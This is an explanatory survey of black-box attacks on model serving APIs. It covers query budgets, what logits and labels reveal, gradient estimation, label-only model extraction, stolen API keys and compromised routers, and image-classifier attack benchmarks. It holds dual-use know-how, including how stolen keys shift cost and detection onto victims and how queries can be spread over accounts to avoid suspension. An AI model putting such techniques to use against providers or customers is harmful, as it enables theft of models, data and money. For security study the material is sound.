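# Black-box attacks on model serving APIs: how many queries they need, and what they do to customers' trust

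## What an attacker can see and do through a serving API

A model serving API (application programming interface) lets a business use a machine-learning model that runs on someone else's computers. The business's software sends an input over the internet, and the provider returns the model's answer and charges for it. The provider never hands over the weights, which are the numbers that training produced and that determine every answer. Withholding them protects the provider's investment and limits what an attacker can do. Someone who has the weights can calculate how any small change to an input will change the output, and an attack that relies on such calculation is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and so has to discover these effects by trial. Each trial is a query, which consists of one input sent to the target model and the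 answer it returns. An attacker's query budget is the number of queries they can make before money, time or detection stops the attack.

Businesses send contracts, source code and customer records through model serving APIs. A successful attack may harm the provider more than it benefits the attacker if it makes customers less willing to send such material.

### The path of a request

A request goes to an endpoint, a web address that accepts a particular kind of input. The request contains the input, some settings and a credential, usually an API key, which is a secret string tied to a paying account. In the typical arrangement that OpenAI's *API Overview* describes, the caller puts the key in the request's header, and OpenAI counts the usage towards an organisation and project. The response includes a unique request ID and the number of requests and tokens the caller has left before the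 limits reset. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and providers measure use by counting them.) The key is a bearer credential, which means anyone who presents it gets access, so OpenAI tells customers to keep keys out of browsers and apps, and offers short-lived access tokens as an alternative.

An outside caller deals with only one component of a production machine learning system, the one that serves predictions. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) count fifteen components in a typical system, from raw data storage to performance monitoring.

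Many customers call models through a gateway or router, an intermediary that holds keys for several model providers and forwards requests to them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router handles a request. The customer sends the request with a credential that the router issued. The router checks the credential, picks a provider account from a pool, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, relays the answer and records token usage for billing. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers accept this intermediary because it manages their keys, lowers costs, gives them a fallback and hides the differences between providers behind one endpoint.

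The customer's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a new one to the provider, so the router can read every prompt and answer. Xie and colleagues add that the customer's software cannot tell whether the router passed on the provider's answer or a substitute.

### Levels of access

How much an attacker learns from one query depends on what the answer contains. A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token it computes a logit, a raw number, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

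P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. With three candidate tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Some APIs return the logarithms of the largest probabilities, called log probabilities, along with the text. An image classifier works in much the same way, with categories instead of tokens.

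Scores help an attacker see whether a change is working. Suppose a filter gives an image a 0.90 probability of being forbidden, and changing a few pixels lowers it to 0.88. The verdict is the same, but the attacker now knows that the change helped. An attacker who saw only the verdict would learn almost nothing from that query. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, accordingly divides black-box attacks that cause errors into score-based and decision-based attacks, as do Bitton and colleagues in their threat model.

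| Access | What reaches the attacker | What the attacker can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | All parameters, activations and gradients | The exact effect of a small change to the input; adversarial examples by direct optimisation; retrained versions; unlimited further answers on local hardware |
| All logits | A raw number for every possible output | Exact probabilities; the margin between first and second choice; estimates of gradients; clues to the model's size and final layer |
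| Top scores | Log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, often 5 to 20 | The same comparisons among the leading candidates; for all other tokens, only an upper limit |
| Label only | The final decision | On which side of the decision boundary an input lies; by repeated trials, roughly how far off the boundary is |
| Plain text only | The generated answer | Whether the answer serves the attacker's purpose; rough probabilities from repeated sampling; training material for a copy |

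At every level of access, an attacker can build an attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in that runs on their own machine, and then try it on the target. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists this transfer attack among the techniques that need only queries, along with manual attacks and gradient-free searches. Attacks guided by probabilities need the next level of access, and attacks guided by gradients need access to the model's internals.

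Sources differ on what to call the middle levels of access. Casper and colleagues call access to probabilities "grey-box", as do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. NIST classes an attacker who sees scores as black-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for a business that has the logs and prompts of its own deployment but not the weights. NIST's usage best suits a comparison of query counts, because a score returned with the answer is part of the output. Readers comparing those counts also need to know whether the attacker had scores or labels.

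Attackers increasingly can't get log probabilities from the newest commercial models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tabulates what the large providers return. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 log probabilities per token, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return up to five in some configurations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 20, but Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned any. Log probabilities are only slightly easier to get in the wider market. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23% of the endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned them when requested.

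Showing only the top 20 scores out of a vocabulary of many thousands makes little difference for a yes-or-no question. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared the full distribution with a version cut to 20 entries, on a task in which a model judged whether reasoning was correct. The cut changed the measure of how well the scores separated good answers from bad (on a scale from 0 to 1) by less than 0.0001, because the tokens for "yes" and "no" were nearly always at the top. A cut-off matters more for tasks that compare whole distributions. *Diff Mining* (2026), which describes a way to find out what a developer trained a model to do by comparing it with its earlier version, names a cut-off of five tokens as a difficulty, because the two models' lists may then share few or no tokens.

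Scores from a live service are also noisy. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the log probabilities varied between identical requests, partly because the provider's hardware processes each request in a batch with other people's. If a small change to the input moves the score by less than this noise, the attacker has to repeat the query and average the results, which leaves fewer queries for the rest of the attack.

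Some serving APIs run models whose weights anyone can download. Chauvin and colleagues found log probabilities on endpoints for such models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. An attacker who knows that a service runs one of these models can develop a white-box attack on a downloaded copy and query the service only to confirm that it works. Bitton and colleagues list this case separately in their threat model, which distinguishes what an attacker knows about a system from what the attacker can access. The attack may still fail on the service, which may add its own instructions and filters or run a compressed version of the model.

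### What attackers want

An attacker's simplest goal is to cause an error, usually with an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In a case that NIST cites, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a classifier misread signs that a human driver would still read correctly. With a language model, the error the attacker wants is often an answer that the provider trained the model not to give.

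Another attacker may want the model itself. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or reproducing its behaviour from its answers. For example, a small translation company could send a million sentences to a rival's hosted translator and train its own model on the translations. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it would give the company a similar product without the expense of the original research. A copy also helps with other attacks. *SoK* (2022), a study of privacy attacks on machine learning, points out that someone who steals a model through queries can then work in the white-box setting. A looser imitation is only a surrogate model, and attacks built on it may not work on the original.

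The third target is private data. For example, a hospital might train a model on the records of its cancer patients and let outside doctors query it. An insurer who already holds one person's medical details could submit them and look for signs that the model was trained on that record. A positive result would reveal that the person was a patient there. NIST calls this membership inference and distinguishes it from training data extraction, in which the attacker gets a generative model to reproduce pieces of its training data. NIST classes the theft of models and the theft of data as privacy compromises. It also recognises a further goal, disrupting a service for its other users.

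### Why a query count is not a price

Research on black-box attacks mostly reports the number of queries. HEART Library's *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, part of the documentation for a software toolkit, calls it the critical performance metric. For a service with a flat price per image this is reasonable, because the count and the bill rise together. Language model providers charge by the token, usually more for output than for input, and the bill for n queries is

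bill = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price), summed over queries 1 to n.

At hypothetical prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the input for an attack of 10,000 queries with 500 input tokens each costs $10. If the attacker needs only a 20-token verdict per query, the output costs $2 and the whole attack costs $12. If each query needs a 2,000-token answer, the output costs $200 and the total is $210, more than 17 times as much for the same number of queries.

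Chauvin and colleagues compared the yearly cost of three ways to check every hour whether a provider had changed its model, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Asking 100 multiple-choice questions would cost $332, and sending 25 prompts with 50-token answers would cost $146. Their own method, which sends one letter and reads the scores of one token, would cost 14 cents, about a thousandth of the cost of the 25-prompt method. Sending one prompt instead of 25 accounts for only a factor of 25, and the rest of the saving comes from a much shorter prompt and one-token answers. These are audits, but an attacker pays by the same formula. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, apply it to attackers who try to slow a service down, and note that such an attack is worthwhile only if the damage exceeds the cost.

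Rate limits also affect how long an attack takes. Providers limit both requests and tokens per minute, and an attack is slowed by whichever limit it reaches first. If the limits were, hypothetically, 60 requests and 50,000 tokens a minute, the attack with short answers would reach the request limit and take a little under three hours. The attack with long answers would reach the token limit after 20 queries each minute and take more than eight hours. Extra accounts shorten this time if the queries are independent of one another. They help much less if each input depends on the previous answer, as when an attacker moves step by step towards a decision boundary.

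The risk of detection is the hardest constraint on an attacker to quantify. The provider knows which account sent each query, and thousands of nearly identical inputs don't look like normal use. If each query had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the account suspended, an attack of 1,000 queries would finish without a suspension about 90% of the time, and one of 10,000 queries about 37% of the time. In practice, the chance per query probably rises as a pattern builds up, which makes long attacks riskier than this calculation implies. An attacker who spreads the queries over several accounts lowers the risk to each one but has to obtain and pay for them all.

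### Public and compromised connectors

Here, "serving connector" means anything that links a customer's application to a hosted model: the endpoint, the key, the gateway or router. A public connector is open to anyone who pays, so an attacker who uses one is an ordinary customer who pays the bill and risks their own account. A compromised connector is one an attacker reaches with stolen credentials.

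A stolen API key doesn't change what the attacker can see of the model. The API returns the same text, with the same scores or none, and the weights stay with the provider. But the provider applies the key owner's rate limits, attributes suspicious traffic to the owner, and bills the owner, so until somebody notices, money hardly limits how many queries the attacker can send. OpenRouter warns its customers that someone with a leaked key that has no credit limit can spend their entire balance, including automatic top-ups. Alerts and revocation shorten the attack. OpenRouter emails the owner when it determines that someone has exposed or compromised a key, and a revoked OpenAI key stops working within a few seconds.

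An attacker who breaches the gateway gains something different and more valuable, because the gateway holds the keys of many accounts and the readable prompts and answers of many customers. The attacker can then collect confidential documents without attacking a model. This kind of loss doesn't depend on query counts, and it may matter more to a business customer than an adversarial example would.

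### Enterprise trust and how to measure it

Enterprise trust is a business customer's willingness to rely on a provider to handle its data and work. Writers on AI safety often invoke it without measuring it. Charnock and colleagues, for instance, expect that deeper access for outside evaluators would raise trust among customers and governments, but they offer no way to check this. Three kinds of evidence about trust are available, and each measures something slightly different.

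Researchers can ask customers, in surveys or interviews, whether they trust a provider and what they would do after a breach. This measures their attitudes directly, but their answers don't commit them to anything. A manager who says the firm would leave may never have to arrange the move.

Customers' actions are also evidence of their trust, including whether they renew contracts, cut their spending, withhold sensitive data or move to a competitor. This evidence is harder to fake but also harder to interpret. A customer who has lost all confidence may stay because switching would mean rebuilding its software, and another may leave the week after an incident because of price. Smaller changes, such as a new rule against sending customer records to the API, seldom become public.

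Finally, economists estimate how news of a breach affects a firm's value by comparing its share price after the news with the price they would have expected from the movement of the wider market. If the shares fall by 5% on a day when the market alone would explain a fall of 1%, the remaining 4 percentage points are the estimated effect of the news. This estimate combines expected losses of customers with fines, lawsuits and repair costs, and is available only for publicly traded companies.

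## How many queries replace a gradient, in theory

### What a gradient gives a white-box attacker

The gradient of a model's score gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the score changes when that number rises slightly and the others stay fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so the gradient has that many entries. An attacker with the weights gets them all at once through backpropagation, the procedure developers use in training, with about as much computation as a few runs of the model. The attacker does this on their own machine, so the target receives no queries.

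The gradient is valuable because it lets an attacker make many tiny effects add up. Suppose an image consists of about 150,000 numbers, and moving any one of them by a single brightness level, out of 256, changes the gap between the top two logits by 0.00001. An attacker who knows the gradient can move every number one level in the direction that narrows the gap, which reduces it by about 1.5. If the attacker chooses each direction at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the gap typically shifts by about 0.004 (0.00001 times 388, the square root of the number count). A viewer would notice neither change, but the first is nearly 400 times as effective.

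### Finite differences

An attacker who sees scores can measure the slopes one at a time. The attacker raises one number by a small step h and queries the model, lowers the same number by h and queries again, and then divides the difference between the two scores by 2h:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] ÷ 2h

Here f is the score, x is the input, and eᵢ is a change of 1 in the i-th number only. An input with d numbers takes 2d queries, so one gradient for the 224 by 224 image takes 301,056. At 60 requests a minute, that is about three and a half days, and attacks usually follow the gradient over several steps, measuring it again at each. A one-sided version compares each raised score with the score of the unchanged image. It needs only d + 1 queries, here 150,529, but is less accurate for the same h.

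The method needs far more queries when the scores are noisy. If the gap between the logits fluctuates by 0.001 between identical requests and the slope is 0.00001 per brightness level, an attacker using steps of one level needs about 5,000 repeats of each pair of queries just to reduce the noise to the size of the effect.

### Random directions

Instead of changing one number at a time, the attacker can change all of them at once in a random direction z, see how much the score moves, and multiply z by the result:

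ĝ = z × [f(x + u·z) − f(x)] ÷ u

where u is a small step. If the score rises, the estimate ĝ points along z, and if the score falls it points the other way. Over many random directions the errors cancel, so for small u the estimate is correct on average. A single estimate is still very poor. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, show that its squared length is up to about d times that of the true gradient, and nearly all the excess is error.

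Averaging over m directions reduces the error. A convenient measure of quality is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. From the factor of d it follows that this alignment is roughly 1 ÷ √(1 + d/m). For the 224 by 224 image it comes to:

| Random directions (m) | Queries (m + 1) | Alignment with the true gradient |
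|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.25 |
| 150,528 | 150,529 | 0.71 |

A short step along an estimate with an alignment of 0.08 moves the score 8% as far as an equally long step along the true gradient, but the estimate takes only a third of one percent of the queries that two-sided finite differences need. Using 1,000 directions may be enough if the attacker can use a perturbation about 12 times as large as the smallest one that works and the score changes roughly linearly over that distance. Noise also matters less with random directions, because changing every number at once moves the score much more than changing one.

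Duchi and colleagues counted the steps an algorithm needs to come within ε of the minimum of a convex function, where any local minimum is also a global one. With full gradients, the number of steps grows as 1/ε². With two function values per step, it grows as d/ε². Using more directions per step reduces the number of steps, and about d directions bring it close to the number needed with full gradients, but the total number of function values stays at around d/ε². They also proved that no method limited to such pairs of values can do better on the hardest functions in this class, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. An earlier analysis by Yurii Nesterov, which he later published with Vladimir Spokoiny, had given a rate that implies d²/ε² steps for the same kind of problem.

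The better figure requires both values in a pair to contain the same random noise, so that subtraction removes it. Hosted models may not meet this condition. When the noise differs from one query to the next, as Chauvin and colleagues observed in the log probabilities of GPT-4.1, the result for single function values applies instead. In the worst case, the number of queries then grows at least as fast as d²σ²/ε², where d is the dimension and σ is the typical size of the noise. Very small noise therefore adds few queries, but with larger noise the attacker needs a number that grows with the square of the dimension.

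### When the attacker sees only labels

A label rarely changes when the input changes slightly, so neither method works directly. The attacker can still use bisection to find where the label changes. Suppose the attacker blends a photograph that the model labels "dog" with one that it labels "car", in proportions from 0 (all dog) to 1 (all car). Unknown to the attacker, the label switches at 0.37. A query at 0.5 returns "car", so the switch lies below 0.5. A query at 0.25 returns "dog", one at 0.375 returns "car" and one at 0.3125 returns "dog". These four queries narrow the switch to a sixteenth of the original range. Ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth and twenty to about a millionth. In general, bisection takes log₂(1/error) queries, where the error is a fraction of the original range.

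No other strategy can guarantee the same precision with fewer yes-or-no answers, because each answer carries at most one bit of information. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proves more generally that, for language models, the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the information each reply leaks about whatever the attacker wants to know, even if the attacker adapts each query to earlier replies. If each reply leaks a hundredth of a bit, the minimum is a hundred times higher than if each leaked a full bit.

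To know which way to push an input across the boundary, the attacker needs the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it, which takes the place of the gradient. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, find it with one bisection per dimension. Starting on the boundary, the attacker raises the first number in the input by a small amount, say 0.01, then bisects to find the change in the second number that leads back to the boundary. If that change is −0.02, the second number has half as much influence as the first. The attacker repeats the search for each remaining number. At 20 queries per search, the 224 by 224 image takes about three million queries, ten times as many as two-sided finite differences take when the API returns scores.

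### A lower bound from the entropy of decision boundaries

A cleverer attacker might need fewer queries than finite differences or bisection require. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a minimum that holds for every method. They treat white-box and black-box access as the two ends of a scale measured in queries. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the data distribution and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. After q yes-or-no queries, the attacker must commit to a rule for perturbing every possible input. The query complexity is the smallest q that lets some attacker cause at least half the errors a white-box attacker could, for 99% of training sets.

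The bound follows from a counting argument. Different training sets produce different classifiers, each wrong in different places. Let P be the largest share of these classifiers that any single perturbation rule can defeat. An attacker who gets q yes-or-no answers can receive at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can choose among at most 2^q rules. Together these rules defeat at most a share 2^q × P of the classifiers. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker therefore needs

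q ≥ log₂[(1 − κ) ÷ P]

The entropy of the decision boundaries is in effect log₂(1/P), where P is the share of classifiers that the best single rule defeats. It measures how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who knows everything except the training examples. If P is one in a million, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries.

Głuch and Urbanke applied the bound to two artificial tasks. In the first, the data lie on two parallel line segments of length m, one for each class, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest of its 2m training examples. The boundary wiggles according to where the examples fell, and an attacker learns nothing about one end from queries at the other. To come within a fixed fraction of the white-box damage, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to m. A straight-line classifier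 on the same data would be much easier to attack, because two bisections find two points on the line, and the number of queries they take doesn't depend on m.

The second task has two spheres in d dimensions, one inside the other, and a small neural network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The network has no preferred orientation, so the attacker has to find out which way the ellipsoid points. Głuch and Urbanke argue that this takes at least on the order of d queries. They prove it for a simplified version in which the errors fill a single, randomly placed cap of the sphere, and conjecture that it holds for the real network. Since about d² numbers describe an ellipsoid, they expect d² queries to be enough for an attack.

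Głuch and Urbanke also derive a minimum number of queries that an attacker needs, which rises with the classifier's accuracy but is small at realistic error rates. It applies if no input is much likelier than average to fool the classifier. They cite a network for the spheres task with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, for which small perturbations could still cause errors on half of all inputs. Even under the most favourable assumptions, their formula guarantees a minimum of only 64 queries for this network. For an equally vulnerable classifier that is wrong 1% of the time, the guaranteed minimum is five.

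The bound applies to classifiers with two classes that don't overlap, to perturbations measured by Euclidean distance, and to queries that return only a label. Attackers who see scores might need fewer queries. The bound is on the number of queries an attacker needs to find a rule that works across the whole distribution. It doesn't cover attacks on a single input, such as getting one forbidden picture past a filter, which are easier.

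*The Cost of Compression* (2025) gives a tight result for a much simpler system, a sketch, which reduces a long list of numbers to k numbers and uses them to estimate the size of the original. An attack with on the order of k² queries defeats the best linear estimator. That count depends on k rather than on the length of the list, although the proof requires a list of at least about k² numbers. The paper raises the question of whether image models are vulnerable for a similar reason, since many attacks on them also accumulate small random perturbations that push the output in one direction. If they are, the number of input dimensions may overstate how many queries an attacker needs.

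### Queries needed for an exact copy

An attacker can copy a linear model with d inputs in d + 1 queries. The model's score is w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b, with d weights and a bias b. It returns b for an input of all zeros, and wᵢ + b for an input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. If a model with three inputs returns 2 for (0, 0, 0), 5 for (1, 0, 0), 1 for (0, 1, 0) and 2.5 for (0, 0, 1), its bias is 2 and its weights are 3, −1 and 0.5. Estimating a gradient by one-sided finite differences takes the same number of queries, because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere and consists of its weights.

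The networks in this line of research use ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Such a network is linear within small regions, and its gradient changes only where some neuron's sum crosses zero. An attacker who sees logits can find these crossings by querying points along a straight line through the input space and looking for sudden changes of slope. Enough crossings for one neuron determine its weights, up to a common factor. Once the attacker has also worked out on which side of the crossing each neuron is active, the layer is recovered and the attacker can start on the next one. Researchers had shown by 2024 that the number of queries and the computing time both grow polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the number of neurons.

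An attacker who sees only labels can't see the slope change. Carlini and colleagues observed that the decision boundary also bends where it crosses a neuron's zero line. Their attacker follows the boundary until it bends, measures the boundary's normal on both sides and uses the two normals to constrain the neuron's weights. This was the first label-only method for which both the number of queries and the computing time were polynomial. The best earlier one needed exponential time, and its inventors had tested it on networks with at most four hidden neurons. Carlini and colleagues tested theirs on a 935,370-parameter network that sorts small photographs into ten classes.

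That test didn't measure what a real attack would require. To save time, Carlini and colleagues calculated the normals from the network's own weights rather than by bisection, assumed at each layer that they had recovered the earlier layers perfectly, and left out the time needed to match bends to neurons. They estimated that matching a million bends in a straightforward way would take weeks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the matching by several orders of magnitude, which reduces computing time but not the number of queries.

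Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. Their main advance is a way to use the bends the attacker has already collected to tell on which side a neuron switches on, so this step needs no further queries. The networks had 784 inputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and were trained on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

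| Target network | Parameters | Queries | Labels that match the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, four hidden layers | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| Clothing, four hidden layers | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| Digits, six hidden layers | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Clothing, six hidden layers | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

The smaller networks took nearly 400,000 queries per parameter. At one query a second, 5.3 billion queries would take 168 years. At a hypothetical $1 per thousand queries, they would cost $5.3 million, to copy a model that anyone could train on a laptop. The percentages come from random-noise inputs, so they don't show how well the copies agree with the originals on pictures of digits or clothes.

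Larger networks would take many more queries. Ito and colleagues made about 265,000 queries per bend, mostly to measure normals, and that number rises with the number of inputs. The photograph classifier that Carlini and colleagues used has 3,072 inputs, which suggests about a million queries per bend, and they found that its later layers can require millions of bends. By this rough extrapolation, a full attack on it from labels would take at least a trillion queries. Ito and colleagues say the main task for future work is to collect bends more efficiently.

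Depth may be a more fundamental obstacle. In an earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), the same three researchers examined neurons that are almost always switched on. Recovering such a neuron directly means finding an input that switches it off, which becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. One such neuron can stop the attack, so they conclude that label-only extraction doesn't always take polynomial time. They propose using information from the next layer to get around the problem.

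All these attacks require that the attacker know the architecture, be able to submit any real numbers as input, and target a fully connected ReLU network that computes with high precision. Few commercial services fit this description. A service that accepts ordinary image files allows only 256 brightness levels per number, so bisecting on one number exhausts the levels after eight queries, long before reaching the precision these methods need. Language models accept only tokens and have a different architecture, and researchers have exactly recovered only the output layer of production language models.

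### What structure and surrogate models save

The dimension counts above describe the worst case, in which each number in the input may matter independently, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually don't vary independently in their effect. An attacker can divide the 224 by 224 image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and change each colour of a block as a unit, which leaves 2,352 numbers to test instead of 150,528. Two-sided finite differences then take 4,704 queries. The attacker loses any part of the gradient that varies within a block, and whether the rest is enough depends on the model. Duchi and colleagues' lower bound doesn't rule out using fewer queries in this way, because it applies to the hardest functions in a class and a particular classifier may be much easier.

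Tokens are discrete, so finite differences don't apply to text. The nearest equivalent is to try replacing each token with every other token in the vocabulary. For a passage of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, finding the best single replacement this way takes about two million queries. A white-box attacker can use the gradient to pick out promising replacements and test only those. Without the gradient, an attacker can still test far fewer by trying only replacements that make sense in context.

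Surrogate models can save even more queries. Głuch and Urbanke point out that an attacker who knows the training examples, and knows that the training procedure is deterministic, can repeat the training. The attacker then has the target's weights without sending any queries, and Głuch and Urbanke's lower bound no longer applies. Few attackers know this much, but many can train or download a model that performs a similar task.

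Such a surrogate needn't be a close copy. If its gradient has an alignment of only 0.1 with the target's gradient, it is as informative about the 224 by 224 image as roughly 1,500 random directions, and the attacker can compute it without querying the target. The attacker can then spend queries improving this first guess, or move further along it and hope the resulting image already fools the target. If it does, preparing the attack took no queries to the target, as in a white-box attack.

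## Laboratory experiments on image classifiers

### The standard experiment

Most measurements of how many queries black-box attacks need come from image classifiers that researchers run themselves. They download a trained classifier and give the attack program only what a serving API would return. Queries are free and no provider can suspend the account, so an experiment can use millions of queries. The usual targets are networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. ResNet-50 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, the size used in the calculations above, and Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, which hold 268,203 numbers.

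The experimenters pick several hundred images and attack each one separately. *STROKE* (2026), which describes an attack that paints strokes over a picture, uses a fixed set of 500. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the classifier has to return one particular wrong label, which the experimenters usually pick at random. Targeted attacks take many more queries than untargeted ones.

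Experimenters limit how much an attack may change an image, because replacing a picture of a dog with one of a car would not show that the classifier had made a mistake. Many let each pixel value change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 13 of 255 brightness levels. Others limit the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered image. Experimenters also limit the number of queries, often to 10,000 per image, and count an attack as a failure if it reaches that limit without fooling the classifier.

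They then report the success rate and the mean or median number of queries. The mean can mislead because it usually covers only the successful attacks, so a method that fails on hard images appears to need fewer queries. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) found this in *Square Attack* when they compared their method with an older one, SimBA, on Inception-v3 under a Euclidean limit. SimBA averaged 651 queries and failed on 35.5% of images, while Square Attack averaged 1,100 and failed on 7.1%. On the images where every method in the comparison succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

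White-box attacks provide the baseline. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, counted how often attacks ran ResNet-50 forwards, to get an answer, and backwards, to get a gradient. DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary, needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes per image. The Carlini and Wagner attack, a more elaborate optimisation, needed 16,000 of each at its default settings. The baseline therefore varies by a factor of several hundred depending on the white-box attack chosen, and so does any estimate of how many times more passes a black-box attack needs.

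Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) report in *Prior Convictions* that an attacker who only wants the classifier to make an error can often stop after a few gradient steps. To test how accurate the gradient has to be, they took a single step in which a random 20% of the pixel values moved in the right direction and the rest moved up or down at random. With each value allowed to change by at most 0.05, this fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. Black-box attackers can therefore use rough estimates of the gradient.

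### Attacks that use scores

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adapted finite differences to large classifiers. Measuring the full gradient of Inception-v3 once takes 536,406 queries, so the attack estimates the slope along only 128 randomly chosen coordinates, changes the image accordingly, and repeats. It also computes the change as a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit the image. With at most 1,500 rounds per image, or 384,000 queries, it fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images. The white-box Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on all 150 with changes about a third as large.

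Targeted attacks were much harder. Chen and colleagues chose a picture of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed and tried to make the classifier label it "grand piano". They succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) estimated the gradient by measuring random directions instead of single numbers. They used natural evolution strategies (NES), which tries each random direction both forwards and backwards. The attack then follows the estimated gradient as a white-box attack would. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a perturbation limit of 0.05, it succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries and a cap of one million.

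In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues showed that NES was close to the best possible method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. In practice, though, an attacker can expect the gradient to change little from one step to the next (the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.9) and to be similar at neighbouring pixels. Their attack, Bandits, uses both patterns by carrying its gradient estimate over from step to step and treating blocks of pixels as units. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a budget of 10,000 queries, Bandits failed on 4.6% of images, compared with 22.2% for NES. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits needed a mean of 703 queries, compared with 1,735 for NES.

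Square Attack uses no gradients. It first covers the image with thin vertical stripes of the maximum permitted strength. It then recolours randomly placed squares one at a time, keeping each change only if it moves the score towards a misclassification, and shrinks the squares as it goes. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because the first layers of these networks process an image in small square patches, and a square of altered pixels fills more of these patches than scattered pixels do. When they instead changed the same number of pixels at random places, each with a random sign, the mean number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401.

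When allowed 10,000 queries per image and a change of at most 0.05 to each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), Square Attack needed a median of 24 queries on Inception-v3 and 11 on ResNet-50. On VGG-16 the median was one, so the striped pattern the attack starts with was enough to fool the classifier on at least half of the images on which the attack succeeded. These low counts come more from general knowledge of how image classifiers work than from information gained about the particular target.

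Having the weights doesn't guarantee a stronger attack if the attacker relies only on gradients, because some classifiers have gradients that are close to zero or point in unhelpful directions. On one such classifier of handwritten digits, a standard gradient attack with 100 restarts left 59.8% of images correctly classified, while a single run of Square Attack left 16.7%. An attacker with the weights can also run Square Attack.

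### Attacks that use only labels

Ilyas and colleagues also adapted NES to services that don't return all the scores. When the service returned only the top label and its score, the median rose from 11,550 queries to 49,624. When it returned only the label, the attack added noise to the image many times and used how often the classifier still returned the target label as a substitute for the score. This version succeeded on 90% of 100 images with a median of 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as with all the scores.

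Unlike the score-based attacks, the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original picture. Each step tries a random move along the decision boundary, then a small move towards the original, and the attack rejects any move that restores the correct label. On ResNet-50 it averaged 1.2 million queries per image, and its final changes were slightly larger than DeepFool's and smaller than those of the Carlini and Wagner attack. It made about 27,000 times as many passes through the network as DeepFool, but only 38 times as many as the Carlini and Wagner attack. The 1.2 million queries include a long final phase of refinement. In one targeted example, the picture clearly looked like a cat to a person after about 10,000 queries, while the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian.

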